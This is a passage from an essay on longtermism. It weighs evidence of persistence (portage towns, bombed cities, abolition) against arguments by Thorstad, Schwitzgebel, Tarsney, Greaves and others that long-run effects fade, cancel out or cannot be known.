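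Canals, locks and railways made portage obsolete in the nineteenth century. The average fall-line county's share of the water-transport jobs along its river fell from 13.1% in 1880 to 2.6% in 1930. But the towns did not decline. In 2000, counties close to a portage site were about two and a half times as densely populated as other places in the same river basins, after adjustment for location. The gap was considerably larger in the late twentieth century than when portage was still useful.

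Several patterns suggest that trade at the rapids created these towns. A river with a larger area upstream would have carried more goods, and Bleakley and Lin found that a 10% larger upstream area is associated with about 4% higher density at the portage site today. In Georgia, Augusta grew where the large Savannah River crosses the fall line. Louisville, where the smaller Ogeechee crosses it, was briefly the state capital around 1800 but now has about a tenth of Augusta's population. The Mississippi is so powerful that no rapids form where it crosses the fall line, and there is no city there.

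Bleakley and Lin favour coordination as the explanation for the towns' survival: people and firms want to be near one another, and portage determined which of many similar sites they would gather at. If people stayed only because earlier generations had built so much there, portage towns should have unusually large stocks of old assets and should shrink as these wear out. Bleakley and Lin found neither. In 1990 fewer than 15% of houses in fall-line portage counties were more than 50 years old, compared with 20% elsewhere in the sample. Portage towns also had about as much housing, road and railway as other places of equal density. Bleakley and Lin could not rule out every other long-lived asset as a cause.

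These findings are strong evidence of persistence but weak evidence that human choices matter. The rapids were there before anyone settled, and if one group of traders had ignored them, another would probably have stopped at the same place. In 1733 William Byrd described the future sites of Richmond and Petersburg as "naturally intended for Marts". The locations also depended on boats coming before railways, but no individual chose that order.

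### Cities that recovered from bombing

In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) tested whether a sudden catastrophe can permanently change the relative size of cities. American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and killed 300,000 people. Some cities lost up to half their population to death and flight, while about 80% of the 303 cities in the study were almost untouched.

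Davis and Weinstein compared each city's growth after the war with the population change that bombing had caused between 1940 and 1947. The coefficient linking the two would be 0 if the damage was permanent and −1 if cities fully recovered. For growth up to 1960, they estimated −1.05. After accounting for growth before the war, they estimated −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so the typical city had regained its place within 20 years. Government reconstruction money contributed little to the recovery.

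Many of the people who returned were survivors going home. Hiroshima also returned to its earlier growth path, though it took longer than other cities. Returning survivors cannot fully explain its recovery, because the atomic bomb immediately killed about 21% of the population.

Davis and Weinstein attribute the recovery of Japan's bombed cities mainly to geography. Bombing left harbours and plains in place, and Japan's most crowded regions have stayed much the same even as its economy changed greatly. The rank correlation between regional population densities in 725 and 1998 is 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. They also think increasing returns help explain why population became more concentrated after Japan industrialised.

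Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, tested the theory that bombing could leave a district too poor to save and invest, so that it would stay poor. Vietnam was a likely place to find such a poverty trap because it was already among the world's poorest countries. In Quang Tri, the most heavily bombed province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

The United States did not choose targets at random, so Miguel and Roland used distance from the 17th parallel as an instrument for bombing intensity. Foreign powers had made this line the border between North and South Vietnam in 1954, and the heaviest bombing fell near it. Comparing 584 districts, they found no lasting harm to consumption, literacy, electricity supply or population density, and no lasting increase in poverty. More heavily bombed provinces appeared somewhat poorer in the early 1990s but then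 grew faster. Extra state investment probably contributed to this recovery. The study compares districts only with each other, so it cannot show whether the war made Vietnam as a whole poorer.

Not all bombed areas recovered. Riano and Valencia Caicedo (2024) found in *Collateral Damage* that heavily bombed parts of neighbouring Laos were still poorer almost 50 years after the war. A one-standard-deviation increase in bombing was associated with 7.1% lower income per person. One possible reason is that unexploded bombs still make land dangerous to farm or build on.

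### When a shock moves a system to a new equilibrium

The portage study found that a temporary advantage had permanent effects, while the bombing studies found that enormous destruction had almost none. A model with more than one equilibrium, a state that people have no reason to leave, can explain both findings, although they appear to conflict.

A hypothetical town loses residents when its population is below 20,000, because it offers too few jobs and shops. Above 20,000, it grows until crowding stops it at 100,000. The site therefore has two stable populations, zero and 100,000. Portage, the carrying of boats and goods overland between waterways, could bring in the first 20,000 people, and the town would keep growing after portage ended. If a war later cut the population from 100,000 to 50,000, the town would recover, and it would disappear only if a shock took the population below 20,000.

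| Study | Temporary event | What outlasted the event | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleakley and Lin | Rapids gave certain sites a trading advantage | Towns large enough to attract newcomers | The towns kept growing |
| Davis and Weinstein | Bombing destroyed buildings and killed or displaced residents | Geography, and ties to the old cities | Cities regained their relative size |
| Miguel and Roland | Bombing destroyed villages and infrastructure | Land, and a state able to invest | Districts caught up |
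| Riano and Valencia Caicedo | Bombing of rural Laos | Possibly unexploded bombs | Bombed areas stayed poorer |

A bombed city's recovery is therefore not evidence against path dependence in general. It could mean that geography allows only one outcome, or that the city was so firmly established that even an atomic bomb did not push it below the threshold. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a study of Hiroshima's individual blocks, found that the destroyed centre was the city's main hub again within five years. The fixed features that the researchers could measure, including natural ones, did not explain why. People may have rebuilt there because they expected everyone else to.

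In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), Davis and Weinstein looked for more direct signs of thresholds in data on eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities, and found none. Bombed cities typically recovered even the particular industries they had before the war. This counts against the idea that shocks easily push cities into a new state. It is weaker evidence that geography explains the recovery, since a coastline does not obviously favour one kind of factory over another, while surviving workers and suppliers would.

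Other shocks have moved economic activity permanently. Miguel and Roland cite later research that found some evidence of multiple equilibria among bombed German cities. Bleakley and Lin cite a study by Redding, Sturm and Wolf, which shows that Germany's main air hub moved from Berlin to Frankfurt after the war and did not move back after reunification.

Duration may explain part of the difference. The heaviest raids on Japan took place within five months, too short for people to build new lives and businesses in other cities. Germany's division lasted 40 years, and portage was useful for more than a century. Geography may also matter. Bleakley and Lin suggest that natural advantages differ more from place to place in Japan than in the flat regions they studied, where many sites would have served equally well. A temporary push is most likely to have a permanent effect when the alternatives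 are nearly equal and the push lasts until people have committed to one.

### Whether abolition was an accident

Moral norms can also have increasing returns. In the eighteenth century, a country that gave up the slave trade while others continued it risked losing business to its rivals. After Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, it had a reason to make other countries do the same, and it pressed them with treaties and naval patrols. Each country that agreed left the rest more isolated. In principle, a world with legal slavery and a world without it could both have been stable, and a small group of campaigners could have caused the shift from one to the other.

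Historians disagree about whether this happened. In *Moral Capital* (2006), which MacAskill draws on, Christopher Leslie Brown asks why an organised British movement arose only in the 1780s, when many people had long disliked slavery but done little about it. Brown's answer centres on the American Revolution. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about slavery, and defeat made many Britons worry about their empire's moral reputation, so opposing the slave trade became a way to restore it. Small groups of Quakers and evangelical Anglicans, with aims of their own, then built the campaign. Without the war, Caribbean and mainland American slaveholders would have remained in one empire and could have resisted Parliament together.

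Other historians emphasise broader forces. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as the sugar colonies declined and industry became more important. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Britain abolished the trade, which makes economic self-interest a poor explanation. But Drescher's work gives a large role to mass petitioning by an increasingly urban and organised public, which would have existed without any particular campaigner. Enslaved people were another force, and their uprising in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, which began in 1791, led France to abolish slavery in its colonies in 1794.

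The timing of early abolition gives some support to the broader view. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780 and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade. These cases are some evidence that someone would have started a successful movement before long even if the British campaign had failed. The evidence would be stronger if they had arisen independently, but they were not fully separate. Quakers in Philadelphia and London exchanged pamphlets and advice, and the same revolutionary ideas circulated on both sides of the Atlantic.

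Economic development did not guarantee the abolition of slavery. Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies in 1802, and France did not abolish it for good until 1848. In the 1940s Nazi Germany, an advanced industrial economy, forced millions of people to work. These cases make it hard to argue that modern industry and slavery cannot coexist, although defeat in war ended the German system after only a few years.

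Brown's evidence is strongest on why the campaign began when and where it did. That makes it plausible that abolition could have come decades later or more violently. The events of the 1780s provide little evidence on whether slavery would otherwise have lasted for centuries. Researchers can compare dozens of heavily bombed cities with more than 200 that escaped almost untouched, but they have only one history of abolition to study, and the British campaign influenced most of what followed.

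## The view that effects fade or cancel out

Sceptics argue that almost any action open to people now has a small expected benefit to the far future, either because its effects will shrink or because nobody can tell whether they will do good or harm. If so, even someone who cares as much about people a million years from now as about people today should usually decide by near-term effects. Sceptics can accept that the slave trade still affects trust and that American towns outlived the portage trade that started them, but they doubt that such cases help anyone choose what to do.

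### Thorstad's three limits

Thorstad argues against a strong form of longtermism, which holds that the best option is one whose expected long-run benefits exceed the expected short-run effects of every alternative. He accepts that this may be true for a few decisions but gives three reasons to think it is false for most.

Rapid diminution is a kind of fading in which the probability of a long-run effect falls faster than its size grows. Suppose the number of lives an action saves in the long run follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten. The chance that it saves more than 50 lives is then less than one in a million, and the chance that it saves billions is too small to matter. Thorstad offers the bell curve only as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on its shape. If the chance of saving at least a given number of lives fell only tenfold each time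 that number grew tenfold, each tenfold increase in scale would add as much expected value as the one before.

Thorstad cites the recovery of bombed cities in Japan and Vietnam as evidence that large lasting effects are rare. He adds that the best-known examples of persistence are disputed, few in number and mostly caused by events whose immediate effects were also enormous. For example, the slave trade has been linked to levels of trust in 2005, but people in 1700 could see that it was a catastrophe without considering such distant effects. The bombing studies are weaker support than they look, because people had strong reasons to rebuild their cities, while many changes in law or custom have no similar force working to reverse them.

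What Thorstad calls washing out is cancelling. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government, but might equally kill the founder's chief opponent. Someone who knows nothing about an action's long-run value should start from an estimate that is symmetric around zero, and weak evidence should not move that estimate far. Thorstad borrows a formula from economics to make this precise. Let σ<sub>U</sub><sup>2</sup> be the variance of the true long-run value before any forecast, and σ<sub>ε</sub><sup>2</sup> the variance of the forecaster's error. After a forecast of s, the best estimate is

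s / (1 + σ<sub>ε</sub><sup>2</sup>/σ<sub>U</sub><sup>2</sup>).

If the variance of forecasting errors is 99 times the variance of the true effects, a forecast of 1,000 lives saved justifies an estimate of only ten. But the estimate is still positive, and a forecast of a billion lives would justify an estimate of ten million. Cancelling defeats longtermism in this way only if forecasting errors grow much faster than the stakes as the horizon lengthens. Thorstad expects the errors to be very large, partly because nobody has a track record of forecasting social change over centuries. The total value of an action is also harder to predict than any single effect. A charity can estimate how many malaria deaths its bed nets will prevent, but the nets also affect population, economic growth and what governments provide.

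Option unawareness, or not knowing about most of the options one has, is a third limit on shaping the long-run future, distinct from fading and cancelling. There may be seventeen children in the world whose treatment for blindness, each on a particular day, would greatly improve the course of history. A donor with $5,000 cannot find them and in practice chooses among half a dozen charities. This limit depends on fading and cancelling, because if a large share of options had excellent long-run prospects, it would hardly matter that people overlook most of them.

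### Schwitzgebel's washout arguments

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2023) gives three independent arguments that what might happen more than a billion years from now should have no influence on present decisions.

One argument appeals to infinity. If the universe lasts forever, random fluctuations may eventually produce new galaxies, and any action will affect them, causing infinite good and infinite harm. The value of giving a million dollars to charity is then a finite benefit plus infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Even a 0.1% credence in such a universe makes the donation's overall expected value undefined.

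This argument applies to every decision made by expected value, so it doesn't count against longtermism in particular. Schwitzgebel's own example is a choice between giving to charity and burning down a neighbour's house. Anyone who still wants to decide by expected value therefore needs some way to set the infinities aside. One way is to ignore everything after the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. Effects in the first few trillion years would then count again. Schwitzgebel replies that if ignorance justifies a cutoff there, it may justify a much earlier one. This reply relies on the claim about ignorance rather than on infinity.

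Schwitzgebel supports the claim about ignorance with two stories that he does not ask anyone to believe. In the first, humanity is almost certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years and to damage the planet in the process. A world with humans and other thriving species is worth X a year, a world with thriving animals such as dolphins but no humans is worth X/100, and a damaged world is worth X/200. Over a billion years, human self-destruction leaves a total of about 5 million X. If people peacefully stopped having children now, the total would be 10 million X.

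In the second story, a nuclear war has a 5% chance of ending humanity but frightens the survivors into caution, which cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. Schwitzgebel argues that people can make up such stories for almost any action, and that nobody has a good way to judge between them.

Small changes to the numbers reverse the conclusions of both stories. In the first, staying alive is better than choosing extinction if humanity has even a 0.5% chance of surviving for the full billion years. In the second, the war loses its advantage if it reduces the later risk to 1.95% instead of 1.9%. Schwitzgebel could answer that this sensitivity is the problem, and he anticipates the first objection by suggesting that a gentler intelligent species might evolve in our absence. But to give the far future no weight,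 he needs the good and bad possibilities to balance almost perfectly. He acknowledges that if the odds were 50.1% to 49.9%, enormous stakes could still decide the matter.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell denies that good and bad long-run effects balance. His *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), a reply to an earlier blog post by Schwitzgebel, argues that wealth, knowledge and good institutions increase humanity's general ability to solve problems, so we should presume that they help in the long run unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Schwitzgebel answered in the comments that there is one, since technology has probably made extinction more likely in the twenty-first century than it was in the seventeenth. Chappell granted this for certain technologies but not for development in general. After this exchange, the cancelling argument looks stronger for economic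 growth than for nuclear war, where the benefits of learning from the disaster would have to outweigh the destruction of much of what people would need to learn from it. Whether people are clueless about the long-run effects of most choices is a separate and larger dispute.

Schwitzgebel's remaining argument is that effects fade. If an action has a 50% chance of losing its intended effect in each century, the chance that the effect survives for a billion years is one in 2<sup>10,000,000</sup>. He then makes assumptions much more favorable to longtermists. He supposes there is a 1% chance that humanity, having survived the next 10,000 years, almost eliminates the risk of extinction and secures good values, after which the chance of failure is 1% per million years. Even if humanity reaches that secure state, the chance that it lasts a billion years is 0.004%.

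The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out what happens before the billionth year. A failure rate of 1% per million years gives an average duration of about 100 million years, so a 1% chance of reaching such a world is worth a million years in expectation. Even if the argument rules out concern for the period after a billion years, most of longtermism is unaffected. Schwitzgebel suggests that the sensible cutoff comes earlier, perhaps at ten thousand, a million or ten million years, but the longest of these is a thousand times the shortest, and the argument does not establish which is right. In the exchange with Chappell, he allowed that a credence of around 1% in humanity's very long survival might be reasonable, and that the stakes could then still outweigh near-term interests unless ignorance or partiality gave grounds to discount them. He later added that he might withdraw this concession.

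### Tarsney's two models

Tarsney asks how fast effects would have to fade for the sceptics to be right. For the sake of argument, he accepts the longtermist view that the best action maximises expected total welfare, but he mostly chooses numbers unfavourable to longtermism. In his example, a donor can spend $1 million on health programmes in poor countries, which would provide 10,000 years of healthy life, or on pandemic research, in the hope of preventing human extinction.

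The benefits of the research start to count in the year 3022, a thousand years after the time of writing. From then on, either of two events can nullify the effect of the donor's choice. A new catastrophe could destroy civilisation, or another intelligent species could arise that would have replaced humans if they had died out. The earlier formula gave these hazards separate rates, r and q, but here r is their combined yearly rate, which is constant. The chance that the donor's choice still matters after t years is therefore e<sup>−rt</sup>.

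| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance that civilisation exists in 3022 (p) | 2 in 100 trillion | All human labour for 1,000 years would raise the chance by at least one percentage point, and $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour |
| Value on Earth (v<sub>e</sub>) | 6 billion healthy years of life per year | Roughly today's level |
| Value around each settled star (v<sub>s</sub>) | 300 million healthy years of life per year | Human settlements on Earth-like planets |
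| Speed of settlement | One-tenth of the speed of light | Cautious compared with what seems feasible |
| Start of settlement | 3022 | A guess that makes little difference |

In the steady-state model, humanity stays on Earth and its value per year never changes. The research adds p × v<sub>e</sub>, or 0.00012 healthy years of life, in each year until the first nullifying event. These gains would have to last about 83 million years on average to match the 10,000 healthy years that the health programmes provide, so the break-even rate of nullifying events is about 0.000000012 a year.

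In the other model, people spread outwards from Earth in all directions at a constant speed. The distance they have covered grows in proportion to time, so the volume they occupy, and with it the number of stars, grows with the cube of time. On Tarsney's figures they have reached about 92,000 stars after 10,000 years and 92 million after 100,000. If n(t) is the number of stars settled by year t, the expected value of the research is

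p × ∫ (v<sub>e</sub> + v<sub>s</sub> n(t)) e<sup>−rt</sup> dt.

As long as settlement is confined to the Milky Way, n(t) is a constant times t<sup>3</sup>, and the integral of t<sup>3</sup>e<sup>−rt</sup> over all future time is 6/r<sup>4</sup>. Cutting r, the rate of nullifying events, to a tenth therefore multiplies the total by about 10,000. The break-even rate is 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years on average.

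| Nullifying events per year | Value of the research if humanity stays on Earth (health programmes = 1) | Value if humanity settles space (health programmes = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Tarsney thinks that with space settlement, the true rate could plausibly be above or below the break-even point. Without space settlement, he finds the break-even rate so low that the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might exceed it, even before counting catastrophes.

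Estimates of extinction risk also fall between the two thresholds or near the higher one. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, cite a calculation based on our species' age that humanity would last at least another 87,000 years in expectation if it faced only natural risks. That corresponds to an extinction rate of at most 0.0000115 a year, a limit well below the threshold in the space model but almost a thousand times the threshold in the Earth-bound one. Risks that people create are probably much larger. Tarsney notes that published estimates of near-term risk generally imply a rate of at least 0.0001 a year, although he thinks the danger may have declined by 3022.

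The thresholds also depend heavily on the other inputs. If $1 million could reduce the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, and a future Earth supported a hundred times as much welfare as today's, the Earth-bound threshold would rise to 0.6% a year. That is half a million times more lenient, and neither assumption is outlandish.

### The first thousand years

Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, who criticised a draft of Tarsney's paper in 2022, object that effects in its model start to fade only after 1,000 years. Someone who doubts that effects last will doubt that they reach the year 3022 at all, and the model applies only to effects that do.

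Strictly, p already covers this period, because it is the change in the chance that civilisation exists in 3022. But Tarsney derives p from the donor's share of the world's labour and uses no evidence about how long the benefits of such research last. If effects also faded at 1% a year during the first millennium, only one part in 22,000 would remain at its end. Reducing p by that factor lowers the break-even rate in the space model to about 0.000011 a year. In the Earth-bound model, the research could never do as much good as the health programmes, even if nothing nullified it for the remaining 500 million years that Tarsney allows the Earth. However, Tarsney considers his value of p far too pessimistic and would accept raising it by several orders of magnitude, which could offset the whole loss.

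Friedman and colleagues also point out that an effect can fade without any dramatic event. A campaigner might teach one generation of leaders to defuse nuclear crises, and the next generation might forget the lesson. Gradual fading is easy to include in the calculation, because a steady loss of 2% a year reduces the expected total exactly as much as a 2% yearly chance of sudden loss. But a rate of loss based only on catastrophes and rival species is too low for most projects. Tarsney expects higher rates for attempts to reform institutions or values than for attempts to prevent extinction, because later generations can more easily undo a reform or achieve it on their own.

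### Why uncertainty about the rate matters

Each of these calculations uses a single rate, but even a small chance of a very low rate can dominate the expected total. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an effect fades at 1% a year and a 1% chance that it fades at one in a million. The expected total is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099 years of benefit,

and 99% of it comes from the unlikely case.

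Because fragile effects disappear first, an effect that has lasted for 460 years has an even chance of being the durable kind, and after 1,000 years the chance is 99.6%. Schwitzgebel multiplies 50% by itself ten million times, which assumes that an effect's chance of surviving the next century stays at 50% however long it has lasted. But surviving many centuries would be strong evidence that the chance is higher.

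Tarsney uses the same reasoning to revise his verdict. He argues that it would be overconfident to give less than a one-in-a-thousand chance to space settlement or, if settlement happens, to a rate of one in a million a year or lower. Together these leave a one-in-a-million chance that the research is worth 47 million times as much as the health programmes, which makes it worth at least 47 times as much in expectation, whatever happens in the other 999,999 cases. Greaves and MacAskill find the same pattern in estimates of future population. A 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10<sup>32</sup> people to the expected total, and how one divides the other 99.99% hardly matters.

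Sceptics can best reply by disputing the small probability assigned to the durable case. In the mixed example, that case contributes a million years multiplied by its probability. This comes to 10,000 years at 1%, 100 years at one in 10,000, which is no more than the ordinary case contributes, and a single year at one in a million. Thorstad's argument from rapid diminution amounts to the claim that as effects become more durable, their probability falls faster than their value rises. Historical records cannot show whether the chance of near-permanence is 1% or one in a million, so even good evidence that most effects fade within a century or two cannot settle the expected value by itself.

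### The charge of fanaticism

A decision rule is fanatical if it ranks any chance of a large enough benefit, however tiny the chance, above a guaranteed moderate benefit. The usual example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to give you trillions of happy lives in return. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but for any small probability you assign to the promise, the stranger can offer a benefit so large that, under a fanatical rule, you should hand over the wallet.

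Tarsney worries that the case for longtermism works in a similar way. The donor's $1 million has a 2-in-100-trillion chance of making any difference in 3022, and most of its expected value depends on further unlikely assumptions about settlement, population and stability. On the pessimistic numbers, the research may beat the health programmes only because of outcomes with a combined probability of one in 10<sup>18</sup> or less. On the more optimistic numbers, the health programmes would win only if a person ignored all probabilities below about one in 100 million.

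Friedman and colleagues think that if Tarsney counts tiny chances of huge civilisations, he must also count tiny chances that a mugger is honest or that one religion's promise of infinite reward is true, and these would swamp any estimate of how many stars people will settle. They also object that his treatment of uncertainty counts vast happy populations but leaves out equally vast miserable ones, because he assumes that, outside the most optimistic scenario, the value of a settled star is not negative on average. A small chance that space settlement would spread factory farming or create suffering digital minds could cancel much of the gain. They still think the good outcomes probably outweigh the bad, so this objection is more a reason to be less confident in the total than a reason to think it is negative.

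Schwitzgebel's answer to the mugger is to lower your credence faster than the promised reward rises. If you give a 1-in-1,000 chance to a promise of $1, 1 in 4,000 to $2, 1 in 8,000 to $3 and so on, you will not pay a penny. This is sensible with muggers, because a larger promise is better evidence of lying. It is less clearly right for the duration of an effect. A claim about a million-year future is not more suspicious in this way than one about a thousand-year future, although each additional requirement (surviving, settling space, remaining stable) does lower the odds.

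The charge of fanaticism is also stronger against some calculations than others. A 1% chance that an effect lasts is not minuscule, and people routinely insure against less likely events. One donor's chance of making a difference is tiny partly because the donation is a tiny share of a large effort. The same is true of a vote, which by Schwitzgebel's estimate has about a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election with ten million voters. Dividing an effort among many people does not make it fanatical if the whole effort would have a reasonable chance of success. The objection is strongest where even humanity's combined effort would succeed only in a very unlikely kind of future. Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement for expected value that avoids fanaticism, so it is hard to say exactly which calculations the objection rules out.

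### Changes that nobody can reverse

Most sceptics make an exception for irreversible physical changes, most clearly extinction. Thorstad's example is the Space Guard Survey, a search for dangerous asteroids funded by the US Congress. It has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. None of his three limits applies strongly here, because survival can last, astronomers predict orbits well, and the option was already known.

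Even here the result depends on how long the future is. Thorstad puts the survey's cost at about $7 per expected future life saved, assuming 10 trillion future lives and a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would end humanity. That figure appears to omit the chance of an impact, which he gives as one in 6,000 per century. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000, ten times what Greaves and MacAskill give for saving a life with bed nets. With 100 trillion future lives, the survey and bed nets cost about the same per life saved, and with many more, the survey costs far less.

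The loss of a species is just as permanent, but a species that has been saved can still die out later. Mammal species typically last between half a million and six million years, so rescuing one from a single temporary threat might make a difference for a million years. If the species still faces a 1% yearly risk of extinction from shrinking habitat, the rescue extends its survival by only about 100 years on average. A species' survival has obvious value to people who study or enjoy it, but its effects on other animals over a million years are much harder to judge.

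Some of the carbon dioxide people emit today will stay in the air for tens of thousands of years, but burning one tonne less coal today may not reduce the amount in the air that far ahead. If someone else burns the same coal fifty years later, the atmosphere a thousand years from now will be almost the same. The difference lasts only if the coal stays in the ground for good, and only until people learn to remove carbon from the air cheaply. In the formula, r is very low for the gas itself, but q, the chance per year that the same state would arise anyway, may be high.

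It is also somewhat uncertain whether warming's very long-run effect would be harmful. Schwitzgebel mentions the idea that warming now might prevent a worse ice age tens of thousands of years from now. Chappell dismisses this as baseless speculation, because a surviving technological society would by then be able to manage its climate. That is a good reply, but it implies that such a society could also undo much of today's warming, which would reduce the very long-run harm of emissions. The harm over the next few centuries is a much firmer reason to cut emissions.

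The exception therefore covers fewer actions than it first seems to. Extinction is permanent, but a project meant to prevent it may not change its probability, or may increase it. Thorstad contrasts asteroids with risks from new technology, where there is less evidence and large industries are hard to influence. His example is OpenAI. Effective altruists, who belong to a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, invested at least $30 million in the company in the hope of making AI development safer. By late 2023, the effective altruists on its board had lost their seats after a dispute with the company's leadership, and the money may have helped to build the kind of system they feared.

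## The view that we cannot tell which actions are better in the long run

Philosophers who worry about cluelessness accept that an action's effects may be enormous and permanent but deny that anyone can tell whether they will be good or bad overall. Sceptics who argue that long-run effects cancel out start from the same ignorance but set the expected long-run value at zero, so people can decide by short-run effects. Philosophers who defend the stronger forms of cluelessness see no more reason to choose zero than any other number. Their view therefore also casts doubt on comparisons based on short-run effects, even the judgment that saving a child's life does more good than paying for a treat.

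### Small acts and later generations

James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) started much of the recent debate. Lenman argued that killing or sparing someone changes who is born in later generations, and so changes most of later history. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves makes the same point about trivial acts. If she helps an old woman across the road, she changes the timing of the rest of their journeys home. They then delay or hurry other people by a few seconds, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born.

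*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells a story from a priest in Passau, whose predecessor claimed to have saved a boy named Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, the rescue had terrible consequences, and so did every earlier decision that led to the rescuer's birth.

Greaves argues that the number of people whose identities an act affects grows with each generation, whereas some earlier philosophers thought that effects die away like ripples on a pond. The effects do not in fact cancel out either. If each of n later effects is equally likely to add or subtract 1, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of n. After 10,000 such effects, the sum is on average about 80 away from zero. If helping the woman is worth 1 in itself, the chance that it turns out better overall is only 50.4%.

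### Simple cluelessness

Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident about which of two acts will turn out better, but she argues that people can still choose between them by comparing their expected values. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. These possibilities cancel out, so helping has the higher expected value because it benefits the woman. Greaves calls cases with this symmetry simple cluelessness.

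Lenman objected that this reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The unrestricted principle contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of red is a half. If they are "red", "blue", "green" and "yellow", it is a quarter. Greaves replies that this contradiction refutes only the unrestricted principle. Medical researchers use a restricted version when they begin an analysis without favouring any result, and someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about a test.

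Lenman also doubted that such a slight reason should count for much. He compared it to choosing between two plans for the D-Day landings when all you know is that one of them will break a dog's leg. But even a slight reason favors an action when there is nothing against it, so Greaves has the stronger argument on this point.

### Complex cluelessness

Greaves finds a harder problem in cases without this symmetry. In what she calls complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen consequences would tend to be substantially better than the alternative's, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them.

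Her main example, which Thorstad also mentions, is the effect of malaria bed nets on population. Nets save children's lives, but parents tend to have fewer children when they expect them to survive. Mogensen cites some studies in which the fall in births roughly offsets the deaths averted and others in which it offsets only part of them. The Gates Foundation maintains that saving children now makes the population smaller.

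People also disagree about whether a larger population is good. It puts more strain on wildlife and public services, but it includes more inventors. Ester Boserup argued that population pressure leads farmers to find better methods.

Suppose a programme spends $4.5 million on nets and saves 1,000 young children, which is close to the cost per life that the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018. Births then fall by between 500 and 1,200, so the population ends up between 500 larger and 200 smaller. Let N be this change, and let w be the effect of one extra person on everyone else, now and later, measured in lives saved. The programme's value is

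1,000 + N × w.

If w could be anywhere from −3 to +3, the extreme cases are as follows.

| | Each extra person costs others the equivalent of 3 lives | Each extra person benefits others by the equivalent of 3 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Births fall by 500 (N = 500) | −500 | 2,500 |
| Births fall by 1,200 (N = −200) | 1,600 | 400 |

These invented ranges show how the uncertainties interact. To tell whether the programme does harm, even someone who is sure that the world is overpopulated needs to know how parents will respond.

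Effects on human survival could matter far more than anything in the table. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, saving the programme's 1,000 lives is worth as much as cutting extinction risk by one in ten trillion. Nobody can estimate that precisely how bed nets change extinction risk through their effects on technology, politics and the environment.

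The principle of indifference does not help here, because the arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few, and no sensible principle requires a 50% probability whenever a debate is inconclusive. Greaves also mentions the political worry that foreign donors who pay for health services may weaken citizens' demands on their own governments. Indifference does not help with this worry either, because the case for it is quite unlike the case that bed nets save lives.

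### Expected values that are ranges

An orthodox Bayesian, who represents beliefs with exact probabilities, would assign a probability to each cell of the table and take the weighted average. If the probabilities are equal, the programme is worth 1,000 lives. Greaves accepts that this may be the right response. But two careful people could choose different probabilities, and neither could give a good reason for preferring their own.

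Some philosophers therefore think that a reasonable person should have imprecise probabilities, which means using a set of probability functions instead of one. Such a person might accept every probability from 30% to 70% that a larger population would be better in the long run, without treating any of them as more likely to be right. An action then has a range of expected values, one for each function in the set.

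Choosing between actions whose expected values are ranges requires a new rule. Under the maximality rule, which Mogensen considers too plausible to dismiss, a person should prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set. Suppose the alternative to the nets is the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children at about $7,500 each. The same $4.5 million would pay for 600 wishes. To keep the example simple, assume that the wishes are worth as much as saving ten lives and have no long-run effects, and that births fall by 500 if the money goes to nets. The last column adds a better design with benefits worth another 100 lives in every case.

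| Expected effect of each extra person on others | Wishes | Nets | Nets with a better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 3 lives | 10 | −500 | −400 |
| No effect | 10 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Benefits worth 3 lives | 10 | 2,500 | 2,600 |

Neither the nets nor the wishes are better in every row, so under maximality they are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. If they were equally good, saving 100 extra lives would make the nets better, but the improved nets are still worse than the wishes in the first row. Actions can be comparable even when their ranges overlap. The improved nets are better than the ordinary ones in every row, so a person should prefer them.

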